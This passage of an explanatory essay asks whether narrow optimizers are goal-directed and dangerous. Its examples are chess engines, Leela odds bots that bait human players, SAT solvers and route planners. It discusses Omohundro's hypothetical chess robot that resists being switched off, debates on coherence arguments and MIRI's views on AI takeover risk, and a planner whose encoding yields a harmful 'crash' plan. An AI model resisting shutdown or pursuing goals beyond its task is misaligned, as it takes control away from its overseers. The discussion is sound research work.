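The chapter also describes a progression of designs that become worthwhile as computing power grows, from systems that always do the same thing, through systems that react, learn and deliberate, to systems that redesign themselves. In Omohundro's formal definition, a separate "shaper", such as evolution or an engineer, picks the best design for each level of computing power. Only in a self-improving system is the shaper part of the system, so an ordinary chess program with a thousand times more memory keeps its old design until somebody builds a new one.

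An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, similarly argued in a reply to the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) that chess engines are safe, whether or not they pursue goals, because their action space is tiny. People could list every output in advance and check that none is dangerous, which they cannot do for a general system.

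Omohundro recommended narrow systems as a first step. One of his safety proposals is a system that runs only on particular hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed energy budget. He expected such systems to be safe but less able to respond creatively to the unexpected. He also suggested that a system should turn itself off if anything is not as expected. Stockfish 19 does roughly that when it receives a position it cannot accept.

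### Does coherence lead to resistance?

Omohundro also needs a reason to think that advanced systems will come to resemble his robot, with a clear goal and a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the 2008 paper, identifies this as a key assumption. It also objects that Omohundro cites human behaviour as evidence for a drive to self-improvement, although many people show no desire for self-improvement in his sense.

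Omohundro's reason comes from economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without being better off by your own standards, and someone could exploit your preferences to take your money. Coherence theorems state, roughly, that an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it were maximizing expected utility. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove its inconsistencies until it acts this way.

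The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts the theorems but denies that they show a system will pursue goals. For any way of behaving at all, one can write down a utility function that the behaviour maximizes:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

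For any system, we can define a utility function that gives a perfect score to whatever the system does. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, and so do Stockfish and a program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order. So you can't tell whether a system will resist being switched off just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

One reader, who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction, pointed out that it needs a change. If the system gets a point at every step, it might depart from its usual behaviour now in order to keep running and collect more points later. The function must therefore give no more points after the first departure. Without that change, even the twitching robot could have a reason to protect its power supply.

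Shah does not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. He expects a system that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, and he thinks people may well build such systems because they are useful. He argues that this is a prediction about people and engineering, and that it does not follow from the theorems. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still imply some pressure toward goal-directed behavior, whereas *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the theorems themselves. A more recent critic of Shah argued that training usually grades outcomes, so it weeds out systems that go round in circles. Another commenter called this a good argument but said it was the extra premise Shah had asked for.

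Omohundro's chess robot is assumed to have a goal about the world, since its utility function counts games won there. Shah's argument therefore doesn't affect the calculation that leads the robot to resist being switched off. It does block the inference from an engine's consistent choices to the conclusion that it would resist its owner. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also denies that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, on the grounds that a robot that has given up chess for checkers is no longer neglecting any goal it has.

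### A broken finger in Moscow

A chess-playing robot has injured someone, but not for any of the reasons Omohundro gave. In July 2022, at the Moscow Open, a robotic arm playing against a seven-year-old boy gripped his finger and broke it. Adults nearby freed his hand. Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the Russian news agency TASS that the boy had hurried his move without giving the robot time to answer.

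Nobody was trying to switch the robot off, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it was protecting itself or its game. The arm apparently closed on a finger instead of a chess piece. A weaker grip, or a sensor that stopped the arm whenever a hand was over the board, would probably have prevented the injury without any change to the chess program. In this case, a slightly richer model of the world that included hands would have made the robot safer.

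## Does a chess engine want to win?

People who play against Stockfish readily say that it wants to win, though it has no way to protect its own power supply. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking as a method of prediction. His main example was a chess-playing computer, and he asked how its opponent might predict its next move.

### One position and three stances

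Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on a3, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c2, a knight on b4 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row, counting from White's side.) A computer playing White has 22 legal moves. Its a-pawn can take the undefended knight. Its rook can also move to e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

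Dennett describes three "stances" from which you could predict the computer's choice. From the physical stance, you work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing signals through the hardware until a move comes out. Dennett thinks this would work in principle but would be pointless labour. But it is the stance that lets you predict a breakdown, such as the computer playing neither move because it isn't plugged in.

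From the design stance, you assume that the program works as its designers intended and work through its instructions yourself. If this one searches two plies deep, you can go through the 22 moves and list Black's replies to each. After the rook goes to e8, Black is in check and has no legal reply, so the program gives that move the highest possible score and plays it. This takes a few minutes here, but nobody could do it for an engine that examines hundreds of thousands of positions.

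Predicting a chess computer's move from the intentional stance takes seconds and requires no knowledge of its program. You suppose that the computer has certain information and goals, and ask what the most rational move would be. It has the position and the rules, and its goal is checkmate, so you predict that it will play its rook to e8.

That prediction can fail. A crude program that looks one ply ahead and only counts pieces would take the knight, and you would have to examine its design to see why. Predicting from the intentional stance also depends on your own skill, since you may not be able to find the best move. If you play Stockfish, the stance lets you predict the result with great confidence, but the next move with much less.

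Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and it counts as one only in relation to somebody who is trying to do so. He does not claim that the computer *really* has beliefs and desires, and a player is free to refuse the intentional stance and "accept its checkmates". He also expects people to switch stances, so the same person might take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's later work means for AI safety, recommends that people stop arguing about whether the systems they build will "be agents".

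### The dispute of 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rely on a similar idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that when Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3* defines an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

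MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, also uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. Nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish play less hard, and if they block its plan, it finds another. MIRI claims more broadly that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. If so, companies that want AI to complete long and difficult projects will get systems that pursue their objectives just as persistently.

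Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, replied to the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions, works with memory and produces output. Simple instructions can lead to behaviour that people cannot predict. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about a program's output from its code. Fortnow argues that this unpredictability is not evidence of desires, and that treating AI systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

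One reader asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, the fact that a machine follows instructions doesn't show that it has no wants. Fortnow's complaint also doesn't fit chess engines well, because people can inspect how they work. "Stockfish wants to win" is shorthand for "Stockfish returns the first move of the line that scores best", which anyone can check against the source code.

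Dennett compares explaining a system by its goals to taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by finding a mechanism that produces the same behavior without any unexplained intelligence. Stockfish's programmers can explain nearly all of its play this way, and most of what they can't explain is inside the small neural network that scores positions. The builders of large language models can explain far less of their models' behavior, so Fortnow's warning applies better to those models.

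The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* makes a more specific objection. It lists things that somebody who was trying to win might do and that a chess program never does:

- bait weaker opponents into making mistakes, or try to frustrate human ones
- seek out more games in order to win more often
- respond to an illegal move by insisting that it has won, or by cheating in return

Many different goals would look like "trying to win" if you consider only legal chess moves. Few of them would still look that way in the real world, and nothing in a chess program's training favours those few. Stockfish keeps track of repeated positions, so the post goes too far when it adds that the program doesn't know that successive boards come from the same game.

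A MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem* replied that the critic was reading too much into the example. The employee said the chess passage was meant to rebut two common objections, that AI will never beat people at thinking tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. For that purpose, chess programs are "just existence proofs". The employee had never heard anyone at MIRI say that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimization.

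Stockfish is a little odd as a proof of persistence, because it doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next. It searches again on every turn with the same evaluation function, which is enough to make a 70-move game look like a single determined effort. This may even help MIRI's case, since it suggests that persistence doesn't require anything elaborate.

But the example creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares. If Stockfish counts as wanting to win, wanting something tells us little about what a system will do outside its domain. If it doesn't, a system can make excellent long plans without wanting anything. Probably the best answer came from another reader of the forum post, who said that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among legal chess moves. That claim is about systems whose domain is the real world, and Stockfish's record can't tell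 us whether anyone will build one.

### Three claims that people run together

"The engine wants to win" can mean at least three things:

- **Prediction:** a goal predicts the engine's moves well.
- **Representation:** the engine contains something that represents a goal.
- **Reach:** the goal covers more than legal moves on the board.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* that the best way to predict a powerful chess program is to ask which move is most likely to win. This works less well when someone understands a weakness in the program. In 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost the first game of a match to IBM's Deep Blue after it offered a pawn in what he called a "wonderful and extremely human move". For the other five games, he avoided giving the computer anything concrete to calculate towards, such as a way to win material. He found that it then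 played without a plan, and he won the match. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the book's supplement, quotes his remark that he could work out the machine's priorities but "It couldn't do the same to me." A year later he lost to an improved Deep Blue.

Even if assuming that an engine wants to win predicts its moves well, that doesn't establish that the engine represents winning as a goal. Dennett himself notes that an intentional prediction assumes nothing in particular about a system's design, so its success can't confirm any theory of that design. A program could look up each position in a long list and play the move given beside it. If the list were good enough, assuming that the program wants to win would predict its moves as well as it predicts Stockfish's, though the program does no search and compares no outcomes. Programmers have built such lists for endings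 with few pieces.

The evidence that Stockfish represents a goal comes from its code. The program tests for checkmate, gives it an extreme score, and picks moves by comparing scores. This meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but it is a goal only in a weak sense. In most positions the search never reaches checkmate, so the program compares its neural network's estimates instead.

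There is no evidence that Stockfish's goal extends beyond the board, and the structure of its search is strong evidence against it. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Deep Blue. Its engineers had a goal that extended into the world, since they wanted to beat Kasparov for scientific fame and promotion, while the machine only searched through moves and steered the chessboard.

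### Engines that play against human weaknesses

Baiting a weak opponent is the only item in the forum post's list that a program can do with legal moves alone. Whether an engine does this depends on how it models its opponent, and some engines now model human players.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Its "odds" versions start the game with a piece missing, which usually loses against an equal opponent. An ordinary engine plays such positions poorly because its search assumes the opponent will always find the best reply, and then every move loses. The Leela team first used a contempt setting, as Stockfish once did, but *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that play got worse as more pieces were missing. The developers then trained special networks. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9,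 2024) describes fine-tuning them on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. In an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, one of these networks started each game a knight down and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

Leela's search changed too. It builds its tree through thousands of visits, each of which follows one line of play. A move's value is the average result of the visits that passed through it, and most visits go to the moves that are doing well. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the search handles the opponent's turns. After a set number of visits, the search records how often it has tried each reply, and from then on it samples the replies in those proportions, even if one of them turns out to be a blunder.

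For example, suppose Leela can set a trap. The opponent has a natural reply, after which Leela wins 80 per cent of the time, and a hard-to-find reply, after which Leela wins 10 per cent. A solid move would win 30 per cent of the time whatever the opponent does. If the early visits went to the natural reply three times out of four, search-contempt keeps that ratio and values the trap at 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5 per cent. Ordinary search keeps moving its visits to the hard-to-find reply until it values the trap at little more than 10 per cent, so it chooses the solid move.

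Joshi tested both methods against a fixed opponent, with Leela starting without its queen.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search eventually gets worse as it gets deeper, because its calculations come to assume a stronger opponent than the one it is playing. Joshi reports that the new method added about 150 Elo points to the Leela bots' strength against people online.

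These programs bait people, or do something very close to it. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, shows an odds bot retreating a knight to avoid a trade, which weakens its position somewhat, and steering towards pawn structures that few people have played. In November 2025 the bots played members of a Jerusalem chess club, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. In the 31 games it began without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The players' average rating was 2166, well above a typical club player's.

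So the forum post is wrong about baiting, at least for these engines. To predict an odds bot's moves, you need to attribute to it both the goal of winning and the expectation that its opponent will make mistakes. Dennett anticipated this in 1971 when he wrote that his prediction of a computer's move might depend on whether it had information about his inability to see four moves ahead. In an odds bot, this expectation can be roughly located, partly in the recorded proportions, which a programmer can read, and partly in the network's weights, which are much harder to interpret.

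The bot's expectations are about people in general, though, not the person at the board. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of its online games, suggests that it could in principle study a player's past games and predict that player's likely mistakes, but it doesn't. It plays as though every opponent is strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given handicap, so if the opening goes badly it will often allow an early draw by repetition. The bot missed some wins this way in Jerusalem, where weaker players accepted these draws. Leela would probably have beaten many of them had the games continued.

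A strong enough player can still beat the model. In early 2026 the Leela project offered $300 to the first titled player who could win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists Jeffery Xiong as the only winner. He scored 20 to 14 at the slower of the permitted speeds after a losing first day.

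An odds bot models a small part of the world outside the rules of chess, the mistakes human players make, but it uses that model only to choose legal moves. By 6 December 2025 the Leela bots had played over a million games, which they got by accepting challenges from people. When LeelaPieceOdds launched in 2024, it declined every rematch offer because the site's rematch button swaps the colours and the bot accepts only certain starting positions.

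## If a SAT solver can encode almost any problem, why is it so narrow in use?

The rules of chess are part of a chess engine's code, so even a Leela odds bot, which models human mistakes, can search only over chess moves. A SAT solver accepts any logical formula in the right format, and the formula can describe a circuit, a timetable or a delivery round. The solver works only on formulas, but people can translate a great many problems into them, so this limit is a weaker safeguard than the chess engine's restriction to chess.

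SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal.

### Learning from a dead end

Nearly all leading solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. It extends a backtracking procedure from the early 1960s, as Gomes, Kautz and colleagues (2008), in *Satisfiability Solvers*, explain. Here is a formula with five variables and five clauses, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

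- C1: ¬r ∨ s
- C2: ¬p ∨ ¬s ∨ t
- C3: ¬s ∨ ¬t
- C4: r ∨ t
- C5: ¬q ∨ r ∨ ¬t

A solver might deal with it like this:

1. Decide. The solver picks a variable that has no value yet and guesses one. Suppose it sets p to true, then q, then r. These guesses are levels 1, 2 and 3.
2. Propagate. If every literal in a clause but one is false, the last one has to be true. The first two guesses force nothing. Once r is true, C1 forces s to be true, and then C2 forces t to be true because p and s are. Both literals in C3 are now false, which is a conflict.
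3. Analyse the conflict. C3 fails because s and t are both true, and t is true only because p and s are. So p and s are enough to cause the failure, and q played no part in it.
4. Learn a clause. The solver adds ¬p ∨ ¬s to the formula. This follows from C2 and C3 by a rule called resolution: from "t or B" and "not t or C", infer "B or C".
5. Jump back. The new clause contains one variable from level 3 and one from level 1, so the solver returns to level 1. It drops its guesses about r and q and keeps p. The new clause makes s false, C1 makes r false, C4 makes t true and C5 makes q false. Every clause now holds, and the solver needed no further guess.

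The learned clause rules out 8 of the 32 assignments at once. A program that only backtracked would have kept q true, tried r false, and run into a second conflict at C5. In a large formula, thousands of irrelevant guesses may lie between the cause of a conflict and the place where it shows up, and skipping them saves a great deal of work.

Many real solvers choose the next variable by a score that rises when the variable helps cause a conflict and decays over time. Solvers also restart often, sometimes after as few as 20 to 50 conflicts, dropping all their guesses but keeping the learned clauses. In 2008, Gomes and colleagues reported that solvers often handled structured problems with over a million variables.

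A SAT solver learns only in a narrow sense. Every clause it learns follows logically from the clauses it started with, so running it longer adds no facts that the formula did not already imply.

### Certificates for the answer "no"

When a solver finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it by substituting the values. A report that no assignment exists covers every possible assignment, and a bug could make it false, so solvers write out a proof.

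If the formula above gains two more clauses, one requiring p and the other requiring q, it has no solution. The solver's proof can consist of the learned clause ¬p ∨ ¬s followed by the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check the first line, a checker assumes the opposite, that p and s are both true. C2 then forces t to be true, which violates C3, so the line follows. To check the second line, the checker starts with p and q true. The learned clause makes s false, C1 makes r false, C4 makes t true, and C5 fails. The checker never has to guess, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver. Current proof formats also allow some stronger steps, such as ones that exploit symmetries.

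The annual SAT Competition has required proofs since 2013, according to a talk by the solver developer Armin Biere, who says people trust the results much more because of this. The competition's *Output Format* for 2026 requires every solver in the main track to write a proof, and the organisers offer checkers that mathematicians have proved correct. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a problem counts as unsolved if the checker runs out of time, and that a wrong answer disqualifies the solver.

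Some of these proofs settle questions in mathematics. Marijn Heule, one of the competition's organisers in 2025, contributed to all three results below.

| Problem | Answer | Size of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean Pythagorean triples (2016): can two colours cover the whole numbers so that no *a*, *b*, *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² share a colour? | Possible up to 7,824, impossible up to 7,825 | About two days on 800 processor cores, with a proof of almost 200 terabytes |
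| Schur number five (2017): how far can five colours cover the whole numbers so that no *a*, *b*, *c* with *a* + *b* = *c* share a colour? | 160 | Several processor-years, with a proof of two petabytes |
| Empty hexagon (2024): how many points, no three in a line, guarantee a convex hexagon with no other point inside? | 30 | About 17,300 processor-hours |

In the first problem, each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 becomes two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. With 7,825 variables there are about 10<sup>2355</sup> colourings, too many for any program to list, so the proof rules them out in groups.

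A checker confirms that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula correctly translates the original problem. For the empty hexagon, Heule and five other researchers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the formula represents the question about points.

### Any checkable problem becomes a formula

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that any problem in the class NP can be encoded as a SAT problem. Leonid Levin independently reached the same result, now called the Cook–Levin theorem. NP consists of the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

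The proof represents the run of the checking program as a table, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Variables record what each cell contains at each step. Some clauses fix the first row, others make each row follow from the one before, and a last one requires the checker to end by accepting. Each cell depends only on a few neighbours in the row above, so the clauses are short. If the checker takes *N* steps, the table has at most about *N*² cells, and the formula is roughly that size. A satisfying assignment contains a solution to the original problem, along with a complete record of the checker accepting it.

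Some problems are harder to encode. A SAT solver checks whether one suitable assignment exists, but White can force a win in chess only if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. Nobody knows a compact general way to put such questions into an ordinary formula. Planning in general is also harder than SAT, because some problems that can be stated briefly have only extremely long solutions. Gomes and colleagues point out that limiting the length of the plan puts planning in NP and makes it easy to encode.

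Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed encoding planning problems as SAT in 1992. According to Rintanen's *Planning as Satisfiability*, researchers saw the idea as a theoretical curiosity until 1996, when solvers had become good enough to compete with dedicated planning programs. The same approach then became a standard way to verify computer hardware, where the "plan" is a sequence of events that makes a circuit fail and engineers hope the solver reports that none exists.

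### A delivery in 58 clauses

Suppose a van and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to reach a shop. Three facts describe the situation at any moment: whether the van is at the shop, whether the parcel is in the van, and whether the parcel has reached the shop. All three start out false. There are three actions:

| Action | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Van at the depot, parcel undelivered | Parcel in the van |
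| Drive | Van at the depot | Van at the shop |
| Unload | Van at the shop, parcel in the van | Parcel delivered and no longer in the van |

Rintanen describes the general method. Every fact gets one variable for each point in time, and every action gets one for each step. For a plan of three steps, that makes 3 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 21 variables. Each step then needs four kinds of clause:

- five for the requirements, such as "if the van unloads now, it is at the shop now"
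- four for the results, such as "if the van unloads now, the parcel is delivered at the next moment"
- six to rule out unexplained changes, such as "if the parcel is delivered at the next moment, either it is delivered now or the van unloads now"
- three to prevent two actions in the same step

Three steps make 54 clauses. Three more clauses fix the starting facts and one requires the parcel to be delivered at the end, for a total of 58.

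A solver could start by guessing that the van unloads in the second step. The van would then already have to be at the shop with the parcel on board, which would take both loading and driving in the first step. That is a conflict, so the solver rules out unloading in the second step, which leaves the third. Next the solver might guess that the van drives in the first step. The parcel would then have to be loaded in the second step, but by then the van has left the depot. After this second conflict, propagation fills in the only possible plan, which is to load, drive and then unload.

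With *F* facts, *A* actions and *T* steps, the counts are

$$\text{variables} = F(T+1) + AT$$

$$\text{clauses} = T\left(L + 2F + \frac{A(A-1)}{2}\right) + F + G$$

where *L* is the total number of requirements and results over all the actions, and *G* is the number of goals. The formula grows steadily with the length of the plan, but the number of facts and actions can grow much faster than the problem seems to.

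A firm might have 100 parcels, 10 vans and 20 places. Each parcel may be in any place or any van, which gives 3,000 facts, and the positions of the vans add 200. Loading or unloading any parcel with any van at any place makes 40,000 actions, and the vans' possible journeys add 3,800. A plan of 50 steps therefore needs about 2.4 million variables and about 48 billion clauses, nearly all of which forbid two actions in the same step. Rintanen writes that early planners had much the same trouble and ran out of memory. Later encodings let compatible actions share a step and replace these pairwise clauses with far fewer. Without the pairwise clauses, the firm's formula has about 9 million clauses.

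Describing each person in a city of a million with 100 yes-or-no facts, minute by minute for one day, would take 144 billion variables, not counting those for actions. A bigger difficulty than memory would be writing the clauses against unexplained change, which require somebody to list everything that could make each fact true or false. In the parcel problem, a parcel can leave the van only by unloading, so theft is logically impossible. That is acceptable for a delivery schedule, but nobody could write such a list for a city.

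### How strong solvers are

The SAT Competition gives each solver a fixed time for each problem. The 2026 results came out in July at a conference in Lisbon. SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, Germany, reports the winning scores in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
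| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The cloud solver, the only one that qualified for its track, could use 32 times as much processor time per problem as the main-track winner, and it solved 9 per cent more problems. The comparison is loose because the programs differ and extra cores are largely meant to produce answers sooner. Still, it suggests that more hardware alone does not let a solver handle many more problems.

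Whether a fast method exists for *every* formula is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Lance Fortnow confirmed this on 3 December 2026 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote him as feeling that a proof "is not far". In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

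In October 2026 AI models at the same two companies had already refuted a related belief, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the version of the problem with three literals per clause, and held that the time any algorithm needs must grow like 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, describes a method that grows more slowly than that, which an internal version of its model Claude found without human input. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives OpenAI's bound, which is roughly

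$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

OpenAI's best algorithm will not help anyone who uses a solver. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can hold. For 100 variables, that could mean about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments. Clause learning has much worse theoretical guarantees, yet it routinely handles formulas with a million variables, because the formulas people care about tend to have structure it can exploit. Conversely, Fortnow argues that even if P and NP differ, solvers could still work well on the problems that matter in practice.

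### The world as a formula

The parcel formula combines a tiny model of the world with a set of actions and a goal, and the solver searches over plans. A reader of Skalse's post imagined the same arrangement with a formula for the dynamics of the whole world, and thought that a super-powerful solver would then look like Skalse's second kind of optimizer, which steers its environment.

The parcel problem can illustrate why. Suppose it has a fourth action, driving at full speed through the shop window, which requires the van to be at the depot with the parcel on board and results in a delivered parcel. Planners of Kautz and Selman's kind try a plan length of zero, then one, then two, and stop as soon as a formula has a solution. The planner now stops at two steps, with the plan "load, crash". No clause represents the window, so the encoding does not distinguish the crash from an ordinary delivery.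 Somebody could add a fact for the window and require it to be intact at the end, but only if they thought of the window first. Omohundro made much the same objection to penalizing particular acts to keep a chess robot from robbing people.

Another reader asked whether the solver would still count as the second kind if it found such plans but did not carry them out. The first reader then leaned towards calling it the first kind, and thought that a solver that also acted in the world would be both. On this view, the step after the search matters a lot. A dispatcher who reads "load, crash" will reject it, but a van that takes its instructions straight from the solver will carry it out.

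A third participant in the discussion pointed out that the solver could be a brute-force search on an arbitrarily large computer, trying assignments in order and stopping at the first one that satisfies the formula. Such a program could be arbitrarily good at solving formulas about our world without ever acting on it. That seems right about the program itself. Running it would use electricity and warm the room, but these effects wouldn't push anything towards the goal in the formula.

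The goal is hardly a feature of the solver either. In the parcel formula it is one clause out of 58, and an ordinary solver treats it like the other 57. Without that clause, the solver would return any legal sequence of events, such as the van standing still for three steps. With the opposite clause, it would find a plan that leaves the parcel undelivered. The solver's input also doesn't mark which variables are actions, because it only numbers them. Their meaning isn't entirely lost, since SAtRes reports that researchers presented work in Lisbon on using AI agents to reconstruct it from a bare formula, but that takes outside knowledge, which a SAT solver doesn't have.

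A solver can, however, use some knowledge of what the variables in its formula represent. Rintanen built one that distinguishes actions from goals. It starts from an unmet goal, finds the earliest time at which the goal could become true, chooses an action that achieves it, and treats that action's requirements as new goals. This rule often found plans far faster than the general-purpose scores did. It makes the solver more like a planner, though the solver still works only within the formula that somebody gave it.

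Most of the danger lies in the encoding and in what people do with the answer. Changing the encoding of the parcel problem turned a delivery into a crash, while changing the solver would affect only how long it takes to find a plan and which one it finds first when there are several. Having a person read the plan offers some protection, but less as plans get longer. The firm's 50-step plan might have several hundred actions, and a plan for a whole society could consist of steps that each look harmless. People could check the plan's predicted effects on any fact in the formula, but not on anything the encoding leaves out.

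The strength of the solver matters too, and encryption is the clearest case. Much of it depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Anyone can write a formula whose solutions are the factors of a 2,048-bit number, using a few million variables, about as many as the parcel firm's problem. Although the domain is completely closed and anyone can check the output by multiplying two numbers, a solver that could handle this formula would do great damage in the wrong hands. People are protected because solvers can't solve it. A former government cryptographer told Basu and Sabin that even a proof that P equals NP might not change that, because it would make encryption breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

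If solvers were strong enough on the right formulas, the closed domain and readable output would not be much comfort. For plans about the world at large, the main obstacle is that nobody can write the formula. People use SAT solvers for circuits, schedules and mathematical problems because they can state all the rules there, and somebody has to do that for each new use. One participant in the discussion of Skalse's post hoped to avoid this work by having a machine learn the dynamics of the world from data. Otherwise, his vision for safe AI was roughly the reader's thought experiment, with a solver that only reports its plans. If that worked, nobody would need to write the clauses by hand, but people probably couldn't read them either.

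## Is a route planner safe because a person carries out the route?

A route planner already reports a plan and leaves a person to carry it out, as that participant hoped a powerful solver would. Its plans are about the physical world, even though it describes that world in little detail. This makes it a better test than a SAT solver of whether search stays harmless because a person can read the answer and decide what to do with it.

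### From Dijkstra's algorithm to shortcuts

The standard method for finding fastest routes is Dijkstra's algorithm, according to Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, a survey of the field. It gives each junction a provisional time from the start and repeatedly settles the junction with the lowest one. On the four-junction map searched by hand earlier, with roads A–B 4, A–C 2, B–C 3, B–D 3 and C–D 8, it gets from A to D like this:

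1. Start at A. The roads from there give B a provisional time of 4 minutes and C a time of 2.
2. Settle C at 2. Going on from C reaches D in 10. It also reaches B in 5, but B already has a 4.
3. Settle B at 4. Going on from B reaches D in 7, which replaces the 10.
4. Settle D at 7 and stop.

Once the planner settles the travel time to a junction, it cannot find a faster route there later, because any other route would pass through a junction at least as many minutes from the start, and no road has a negative travel time.

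Dijkstra's algorithm ignores direction. A search from Munich to Berlin also settles every Austrian junction that is closer to Munich than Berlin is. A* search (pronounced "A star") reduces this waste by ranking each junction by its time from the start plus an estimate of the time still to go. Suppose the program has lower bounds of 3 minutes from B to D and 6 minutes from C to D. Then B ranks at 4 + 3 = 7 and C at 2 + 6 = 8, so the program settles B, reaches D in 7 minutes and never explores C.

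The estimate must not be too high. If the program wrongly estimated that D was 9 minutes from B, B would rank at 13, and the program would go through C, reach D in 10 minutes and return the wrong route. The straight-line distance divided by the top speed is a safe estimate, but Bast and colleagues report that it speeds up the search little or not at all on real roads. Travel times to a few landmarks work much better. If the landmark is Lisbon, and a junction is 100 minutes from it and the destination is 40, the junction must be at least 60 minutes from the destination.

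The largest gains come from preparing the map before anyone asks for a route. Contraction hierarchies remove junctions one at a time, from least to most important, and add a shortcut between two neighbours wherever the only fastest path between them ran through the removed junction. Removing C from the small map requires no shortcut, because going through C saves no time on trips between A, B and D. Removing B then requires a 7-minute shortcut from A to D, which stands for A–B–D. A query searches from both ends and moves only towards more important junctions, so on a long trip it soon stops considering side streets.

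Bast and colleagues compared methods on a road network of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Each query was for the travel time between two random points.

| Method | Preparation | Junctions examined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | None | 9,326,696 | 2.2 seconds |
| Dijkstra's algorithm from both ends | None | 4,914,804 | 1.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 5 minutes | 280 | 110 microseconds |
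| Hub labels | 37 minutes | None | 0.56 microseconds |
| Table of every travel time (estimated) | 145 hours | None | 0.06 microseconds |

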